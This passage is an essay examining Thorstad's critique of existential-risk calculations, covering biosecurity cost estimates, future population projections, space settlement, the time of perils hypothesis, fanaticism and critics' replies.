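(The revised Model 1 figures differ from Thorstad's. He gives the lower end of N as 0.005, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005, so his upper costs are ten times too low. At r = 1%, b can't exceed 1%, so the table caps it there.)

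At a total risk of 1% a century, the first correction changes almost nothing, because two effects happen to cancel. A constant risk of 1% shortens the expected future from 10,000 centuries to about 100, which makes the programme a hundred times less valuable. But Thorstad's formula also assumes that the cut in risk lasts for ever, which makes the programme about a hundred times more valuable.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie propose a cut in risk that lasts one century. They write that the $250 billion buys "1 century's worth of global protection", and N counts the threats in one century. But Thorstad says they ask about a 1% reduction across all time periods, and charges them with the first mistake as well as the second. The columns for a cut in this century are therefore the fair test of their programme, and the others describe a more generous programme than they proposed.

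This answers one objection to them but doesn't improve their estimates, because the fair columns show the worse results. They assume that each extinction averted adds 10,000 centuries of human life. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the right number is five, which raises the cost per life-year by a factor of 2,000. At 1%, the cost rises by a factor of 100. Their original figures are about right only if the total risk is around 0.01% per century or lower, which is close to the natural rate.

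Ord didn't see how this mistake differed from the first, and for this programme they are equivalent, since both concern how long the future will last. He also thought it reasonable to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself bring the expected future above a million years. He said it would be more contentious to assume that the risk stays high. Another commenter asked why that would be more contentious, and called this the central disagreement.

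In a footnote, Thorstad raises a further problem that Ord found more interesting. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk and the length of the future separately and then multiply them. But the riskiest futures are also the shortest, so multiplying separate averages overstates the number of life-years at stake, even for someone who expects the danger to pass.

Whether the programme is still worth funding depends on the alternatives. Thorstad compares it with the best global health charities, which save a life-year for about $100. On Model 3 with a 20% risk, the programme costs at least 350 times as much. It still meets the standards of rich countries' health systems, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie say will usually pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. Their main comparison was with work against smaller biological attacks, which they estimate costs at least $250,000 per life-year.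 On Models 1 and 3, preventing extinction still costs less per life-year than that work.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie had also published figures for policymakers who care mostly about the near future. With a discount rate of 1% a year, Model 3 gives a cost of $110,000 to $310,000 per life-year, higher than in Thorstad's result. This is expected, because a 1% annual discount is equivalent to a 63% risk per century.

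The version published in *Ethics* gives more prominence to the comparison with global health. Thorstad has explained that the draft he submitted claimed only that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk would be far from astronomical. A referee found this too weak. The published introduction makes the stronger claim that, under many assumptions, projects to help people now are more valuable than efforts to reduce existential risk, even in models that leading effective altruists have proposed. (Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.) The biosecurity figures support this stronger claim only for someone who expects substantial risk to continue for many centuries.

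### Population

The third charge concerns estimates of how many people will live in the future, and it doesn't depend on risk. MacAskill pictures humanity as stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. About ten figures' worth of people have lived so far. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for another 500 million years, there will be five million more figures, enough to fill 20,000 pages. Greaves and MacAskill estimate 10²⁷ future lives for a civilisation that settles the solar system and 10³⁶ for one that settles the Milky Way. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, cites an estimate of 10⁵².

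These figures come from multiplying the number of people a region could support by the time they might live there. Thorstad objects that populations no longer grow to the size a region can support. For most of history, people had as many children as the food supply allowed. Now the Earth could support far more than eight billion people, yet the average woman has about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965. In 2022 the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea. A population shrinks in the long run if the average stays below about two, and there is no obvious reason for birth rates to stop falling at that level. The demographers Thorstad cites expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline.

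The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the decline never reversed and fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. That is two or three of MacAskill's five million stick figures. If two births per woman keep the population steady, then at 1.66 each generation is 83% the size of the one before, and all later generations together are only about five times as large as the one being born now. Even at 1.8 births per woman, they get about 30 billion.

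On this projection, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, as in Bostrom's example, would save 200 to 300 future lives, even if humanity faced no other danger. Thorstad also concludes that raising the birth rate and preventing medium-sized disasters could each matter at least as much as preventing extinction. On disasters, he cites the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that a war or famine in the coming decades might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

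The projection adds little to the other corrections for a pessimist who expects humanity to stay on Earth. With ten billion lives and a constant 20% risk per century, the expected number of future lives is already only 40 billion. The projection matters much more to someone who expects the danger to pass, because a safe future is worth less if few people will live in it.

Geruso and Spears's total requires that no group anywhere maintains its population indefinitely. One objection is that groups with many children will make up a growing share of humanity until the decline reverses. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling fast even in those groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that such groups would need many centuries to become a large share of the population. The first two points have some force, but the third is weaker because many centuries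 is a short time on the scale of this argument. A group of one million people growing by 0.5% a year would number eight billion in about 1,800 years.

Others expect birth rates to rise as technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad points out that washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours all arrived while birth rates fell. This is a good reason not to count on the next invention to raise them, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen over the next ten thousand years.

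Digital minds would avoid this problem. Thorstad leaves them out of his projections because he thinks it unclear whether they are possible, how likely they are, and what their lives would be worth. But he concedes that a digital population programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to reach the limits of its environment. Longtermists usually favour digital minds because more of them could exist, and this is a second reason to favour them. Thorstad adds that anyone who accepts it may have to put the safety of digital populations ahead of the welfare of future humans, and he leaves readers to judge that implication.

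Ord replied that the number of people a place can support is a rough but defensible guide to its long-run population, and probably a better one than extrapolating present trends for millions of years. He agreed that estimates should include cases of permanent decline, but thought this would hardly change the expected value. If there is a 90% chance of Geruso and Spears's future and a 10% chance of 10¹⁴ lives, the average is still 10¹³.

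### Settling the stars

Thorstad also tests what happens if population grows as fast as resources allow. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. The first produces 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, and the second slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that settlers then leave Earth in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and that every star they reach supports 5% as much value as the Earth does now. Thorstad reports that the second option is better if the annual risk of extinction is below 0.000135, about 1.3% per century.

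Thorstad then considers slower settlement. People who arrive somewhere with plenty of room have little reason to leave, so he assumes each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out another. Stars in the Milky Way are about five light years apart on average, so the frontier moves at 0.005 times the speed of light. At that speed, the long-term option is better only if the annual risk is below 0.0000145, or about 0.15% per century.

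The frontier is 20 times slower, so at any date the settled region has only one eight-thousandth of its former volume, but the threshold falls by a factor of only about nine. The value of settlement is roughly proportional to the cube of the speed divided by the fourth power of the risk, so a modest fall in risk makes up for a great loss of speed. The answer is therefore very sensitive to the risk, which nobody knows. For this reason, a commenter named Richard, in the discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, preferred Tarsney's treatment, which allows for uncertainty about the risk, whereas Thorstad works with one value at a time.

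### Are these mistakes?

The title of Thorstad's paper alludes to a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", in which Parfit (1984) criticised common ways of reasoning about what individuals owe when many people act together. One is the belief that an act's effects don't matter if they are too small to notice, even though many such acts together can do great harm. Ord thought the allusion unfair because Parfit had found errors in moral reasoning, whereas Thorstad accepts the moral reasoning and disputes only assumptions about future risk and population. Ord called this a disagreement about modelling, thought Thorstad's assumptions more misleading than the ones they replaced, and found the word "mistakes" a little insulting to colleagues.

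Thorstad thanked him and did not defend the word in that discussion, but he kept it in the title of the journal version, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (Thorstad 2024). In the working paper, he defends the word on the grounds that these calculations leave out morally important things and so direct the debate to the wrong questions. But in a later comment on how to argue with opponents, he wrote that the most interesting disagreements are about probabilities, utilities and decision theories, not "elementary mistakes about multiplication".

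Ord's complaint is fair for population, where both sides are guessing about the distant future, and for Bostrom, whose multiplication is correct on his assumptions. The word "mistake" suits the biosecurity estimate better. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their 2% risk for engineered pandemics from the same survey that put the total risk at 19%, but then valued survival as if nothing else could end humanity for a million years. They could have defended this by arguing that the other dangers would soon pass, but their calculation leaves those dangers out.

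Thorstad also offers a reading of his results that doesn't depend on calling the omissions mistakes. They may show that the value of preventing extinction is hard to predict. If well-known calculations overlooked three factors that each change the answer by orders of magnitude, there are probably others that nobody has noticed. He doesn't say whether those would raise or lower the estimates. Longtermists often worry that nobody can foresee the distant effects of an action. Some hope that preventing extinction is an exception because the dangers are visible now, and this reading weakens that hope.

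## Does a small chance of lasting safety restore the case?

Most of Thorstad's critics dispute how he uses his models rather than the models themselves. They argue that we know too little about the world in a thousand years to be nearly certain that existential risk will stay high. Lasting safety would make the future enormously valuable, so even if we assign it only a small probability, it could outweigh every other possibility in the expected value.

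The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) gives the clearest version of this argument in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He writes that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough, whatever the other 99% implies, unless that 99% includes equally large stakes on the other side. A critic would have to show that the scenario most favourable to longtermism is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". In the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Askell and Neth turn Thorstad's result into a dilemma. They argue that optimists expect humanity to survive anyway, while pessimists expect another catastrophe soon after the one they prevent. Chappell gives them the same reply.

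Murphy's post *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling* (2024) graphs Thorstad's corrections. A commenter objected that a 1% chance of lasting safety only means "lopping off the last two zeros" from an astronomical number, and Murphy accepted the point. The commenter is almost certainly Chappell, who has described making the same criticism of another sceptic, Eric Schwitzgebel.

Bentham's Bulldog supposes that there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring the risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that a humanity saved from one catastrophe would survive long enough to do it. Together, these make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable. But if the estimate of 10⁵² future lives has even a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is 10⁴⁸. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would then save an expected 10²⁸ lives, or 10²⁶ after the hundredfold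 reduction.

### What the credence has to be about

Uncertainty about the level of risk doesn't help if the risk is the same in every century. Someone who gives even odds to a constant risk of 20% and one of 0.01% would value the world at about 5,000v, nearly all of it from the safer possibility. But on the Simple Model a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v at either figure, and so 0.1v on average. No cut is worth more than v on that model, whatever the value of r, so averaging over values of r can't give more than v either.

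It does help to give some credence to a risk that is high now and low later. With a risk of 20%, a 10% cut and two dangerous centuries, the cut gains about 0.016v/r_l once the danger has passed. Someone with credence p in that scenario should therefore add

p × 0.016v/r_l

to the value of the cut.

| Credence in lasting safety | r_l = 10⁻⁴ | r_l = 10⁻⁶ | r_l = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16v | 1,600v | 160,000v |
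| 1% | 1.6v | 160v | 16,000v |
| 0.01% | 0.016v | 1.6v | 160v |
| One in a million | 0.00016v | 0.016v | 1.6v |

If the risk otherwise stays at 20%, a 1% credence in a later risk of 10⁻⁴ raises the value of the cut from 0.1v to about 1.7v. The increase is large, but the value of 1.7 centuries is not astronomical. A one-in-a-million credence in the same future adds almost nothing, but it adds 1.6v if the later risk is instead 10⁻⁸. Defenders can make up for a lower credence by imagining a safer future, unless the credence falls at least as fast as the risk.

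If people stay on Earth and each century has the same value, the value that lasting safety can add is limited. A risk of 10⁻⁸ per century gives an expected future of ten billion years, which is longer than the sun will last. If the future ends after a billion years, it can't be worth more than ten million v, and a one-in-a-million credence in lasting safety can't add more than 0.16v. So anyone relying on credences that small must also assume that people will leave Earth or that later centuries will be more valuable.

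A more valuable future can restore the case even without lasting safety. In the earlier example where value jumps to a billion v per century after ten centuries, the cut in risk was worth 10.7 million v with the risk at 20% throughout. A 1% credence in that jump adds 107,000v to the cut's expected value. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that a space civilisation bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years might still create immense value first, perhaps in the form of happy digital minds.

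In the comments on Chappell's post, tobycrisford argued that the charge of overconfidence also applies to a 10% credence in lasting safety. That credence sounds more modest than one of 10⁻²⁰, but anyone who holds it must also think that humanity, if still alive after the danger has passed, would have almost no chance of dying out in any given century. The commenter later withdrew the objection after working out that the risk in the Nth century only has to fall in proportion to 1/N for the future to have infinite expected value.

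This infinity is less impressive than it sounds. Let the risk be one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven after that, and so on. The chance of surviving N centuries is then 4/(N + 4), and the sum of these chances has no upper limit. But it grows so slowly that the first billion years are worth only about 58v, and a 10% cut in this century's risk gains about 1.5v of that. (If value also grows linearly, the cut gains about a million v.)

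There is also a problem with expecting a 1/N decline on the grounds that long survival would be evidence of a low risk. The cut is worth more than 0.1v only if the danger itself falls, and evidence that the risk was low all along doesn't show that it fell.

### Twenty scenarios

Muñoz Morán's model, built for Rethink Priorities, combines four paths for risk with five for value and uses years instead of centuries. The table shows the value of a 0.01% relative reduction in risk lasting five years, in multiples of the present year's value.

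| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

If value is constant, the cut in risk is about 18 times as valuable under a time of perils as under constant risk. With cubic growth, it is about 160,000 times as valuable, because safety lets humanity reach the centuries that hold most of the value. A second dangerous period reduces that value by only about a fifth. Under logistic growth, even constant risk gives 180 years.

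Muñoz Morán doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, but someone who gives 1% to a time of perils with cubic growth and 99% to constant risk and value gets an average of 546 years, practically all of it from the 1%. This illustrates Chappell's argument, and it also means the answer depends almost entirely on the scenario people know least about. Muñoz Morán warns that there is very little data to fit such a model to, and advises against putting much confidence in any particular estimate.

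### Is 1% a small number?

Thorstad replied in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10)* on his blog Reflective Altruism. He calls his critics' move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He says they give lasting safety a modest-looking probability instead of arguing for it, then rely on the size of the stakes to make their case.

Anyone can defend any claim by saying that it has a small chance of being true. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless stories about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must be very improbable. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims, including that risk falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 and stays that low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad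 doesn't think it's obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

The comparison with carols is unfair. Mathers, commenting on the post, pointed out that the risk could fall in many different ways, and that people have a lasting motive to lower it because they generally don't want humanity to die. Hardly anyone wants endless carols. Mathers would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's figure were below one in 10,000, but thought the matter very hard to assess. The motive is a good reason to expect people to try to lower the risk, but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed every time for a million years.

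Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was only an illustration, and that he had not been trying to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. He also denied that Thorstad could treat his own starting probabilities as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. As evidence, he cited Shulman's argument that civilisation could become stable within a few centuries.

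Chappell has a point about the wording of the 2022 paper. In the abstract, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concludes that pessimism may count against the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. That doesn't follow if "probably false" could mean a 10% chance of being true. Thorstad answered that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he calls the arguments "inconclusive" so that readers can judge how badly the arguments fail. He had granted the main point in a 2022 forum discussion, where he agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would produce astronomical value on many assumptions. The two disagree about the size of the probability, and neither has derived one.

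The calculation should also include small chances of terrible futures. Murphy added possible futures of mass suffering to the model, along with equally large improvements in wellbeing, and found that they had roughly opposite effects, so the result depends on which is more likely. Another commenter argued that if tiny chances count, so does the chance that human extinction would leave room for aliens who are much better at turning resources into happiness. The commenter thought this was silly, but asked why longtermists could ignore it while counting equally speculative human futures. Chappell answers that common sense still gives some guidance. He thinks good government and education are more likely to improve the distant future than to harm it, and that nuclear war is more likely to harm it.

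### Shedding zeros

Thorstad's other answer is that longtermists use this reply too often. In his book manuscript, *Beyond Longtermism*, he follows a strategy he calls "shedding zeros". He collects many objections that each take some orders of magnitude off the value of longtermist projects, rather than looking for one decisive objection.

In the podcast interview *David Thorstad: Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, Thorstad explained how objections to longtermism add up. Longtermists say their best projects are 10 or 15 orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. Whenever he presents an objection, someone asks whether they couldn't accept it and still be a longtermist. One listener might give up eight orders of magnitude over population, and another might give up nine over the time of perils. Each could still be a longtermist, but a person who accepted both objections would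 lose seventeen orders of magnitude, which is more than the advantage longtermists claim.

Bentham's Bulldog offers a cautious calculation that starts from 10³⁰ future lives and divides by a million to allow for various doubts, leaving 10²⁴. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. On those figures, each dollar saves about 10¹⁰ lives in expectation. A dollar spent on bed nets saves one five-thousandth of a life, so the longtermist estimate could fall by almost fourteen orders of magnitude before bed nets matched it.

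The case is much weaker if humanity stays on Earth. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives and no discount for doubt, the same spending is ahead by fewer than six orders of magnitude. A 1% credence in lasting safety would reduce that lead by two. Most of the orders of magnitude in the larger estimates come from space settlement and digital minds, and a longtermist who relies on those must also discount for the doubts about them.

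Adding up the losses can exaggerate them, though. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of lasting safety, an enormous population and vast numbers of digital minds. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million, which takes six zeros off the estimate. But an AI able to keep the peace might also run digital minds, and these could settle space more easily than people can. If lasting safety would make an enormous population 50% likely, and the two together would make digital minds 50% likely, the chance of all three is 0.25%, which takes off fewer than three zeros.

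The connection could also go the other way, since many rival digital populations might make the future more dangerous. And an argument that removes a doubt about safety won't remove some doubts unrelated to AI, such as whether people have duties to those alive now that outweigh benefits to the far future.

A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post similarly complained that longtermists who reply in this way need technology that can remove nearly all other risks and people who choose to create a huge population, in addition to a large future and a dangerous technology. The commenter thought this longer argument would attract fewer supporters and funders.

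### Fanaticism

An argument that relies on a chain of small probabilities is also open to the charge of fanaticism, which means letting tiny chances of enormous value decide what to do. The classic example is Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of an infinite heavenly reward is supposed to be enough reason to believe in God. Someone who always maximises expected value has to accept such bets. Others avoid them by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad cites thresholds of around one in 100,000 from Condorcet, one in a million from Borel, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

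Greaves and MacAskill reply that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet. The chance they give of averting an AI catastrophe, 1 in 100,000, is ten times higher. Thorstad thinks this reply may succeed for ordinary uncertainty about facts. But averting a catastrophe brings an astronomical benefit only if several further claims are true, and the chance that they are all true can be very small.

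An example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose an effort cuts a 20% risk by one ten-thousandth of itself, and there is a 1% chance that two dangerous centuries will end in lasting safety. The chance that this effort makes the difference between extinction and a long, safe future is

0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷

This is below Borel's threshold but hundreds of millions of times above Monton's.

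Tarsney tests longtermism on empirical assumptions that he chose to be unfavourable to it. If people maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities, he finds that "the case for longtermism looks robust". But on some plausible views of the world, the advantage of longtermist projects depends heavily on those probabilities. The case may therefore need either "plausible but non-obvious empirical claims" or a tolerance for fanaticism. Someone who puts the chance of lasting safety at around 1% can rest the case on the empirical claims, but at one in a billion it would be hard to defend without fanaticism.

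Thorstad's critics disagree with each other about this. In the earlier post *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell rejects the idea of spending 99.9% of the world's resources on existential risk, and he gives almost no credence to strangers who promise astronomical rewards for a small payment. Bentham's Bulldog accepts fanaticism and thinks the expected value of reducing existential risk is infinite. A commenter replied that if one action has infinite expected value, then every action does, because there is some chance of an infinitely good future whatever anyone does. The calculation would then give no reason to prefer reducing risk to anything else.

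Rejecting fanaticism has a drawback too. It usually seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger benefit. But someone who keeps making that trade will end up with a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit, so an opponent of fanaticism has to refuse one of the trades.

### Does averting one catastrophe bring safety closer?

Longtermists often estimate the value of the future as p × V, where p is the chance of reaching lasting safety and V is the value of the future if humanity reaches it. In the discussion of Mathers's post, Vasco Grilo objected that he knew of no model showing how lowering near-term extinction risk raises p. He wrote that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. He also suggested that raising V by 1%, for example through global health charities or work on invertebrate welfare, might be cheaper than raising p by 1%.

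In Thorstad's formula, a world saved from extinction this century faces the same later dangers as any other. If this century and the next each carry a 20% risk, the saved world has an 80% chance of reaching safety. Grilo thinks that in most of the worlds people manage to save, humanity would die out slightly later. If such a world had only a 1% chance of reaching safety, the cut in risk that is worth 160v in Thorstad's table would be worth about 2v. The objection can therefore reduce the longtermist's estimate by a further factor of roughly 100, although Bentham's Bulldog has already allowed a factor of 10 for it.

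How far Grilo is right depends on the danger. If people avoid a nuclear war by luck, the weapons and the quarrel remain, but a deflected asteroid is much less likely to threaten them again.

Trammell also used asteroids as his example in the same discussion in May 2025. He said that, as far as he could see, every important argument Thorstad had made against longtermism or the astronomical value of reducing risk "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". The paper he went through, however, was *The Scope of Longtermism*, which argues that there are relatively few decisions in which the best available action does most of its good in the far future. Trammell answered that Greaves and MacAskill had already found such an action for anyone with a dollar to give away. They argue that donations to asteroid monitoring do more than twice as much good in the long term as donations to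 GiveWell's top charity do in the short term.

This doesn't answer the argument about pessimism. Trammell said he had emailed Thorstad an objection to the time of perils paper the previous November, and that Thorstad had replied only that he was too busy to consider it. Trammell didn't explain the objection in the discussion. He later agreed that a direct response to Thorstad had become worthwhile, but said the few people who had been working on the case for longtermism had mostly moved on, mainly because AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

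Another commenter doubted the asteroid example, arguing that if AI is likely to kill everyone within a few decades, watching for asteroids protects people only for those decades. This is Thorstad's point about background risk. Trammell called the argument perfectly reasonable, though he could not find it in *The Scope of Longtermism*.
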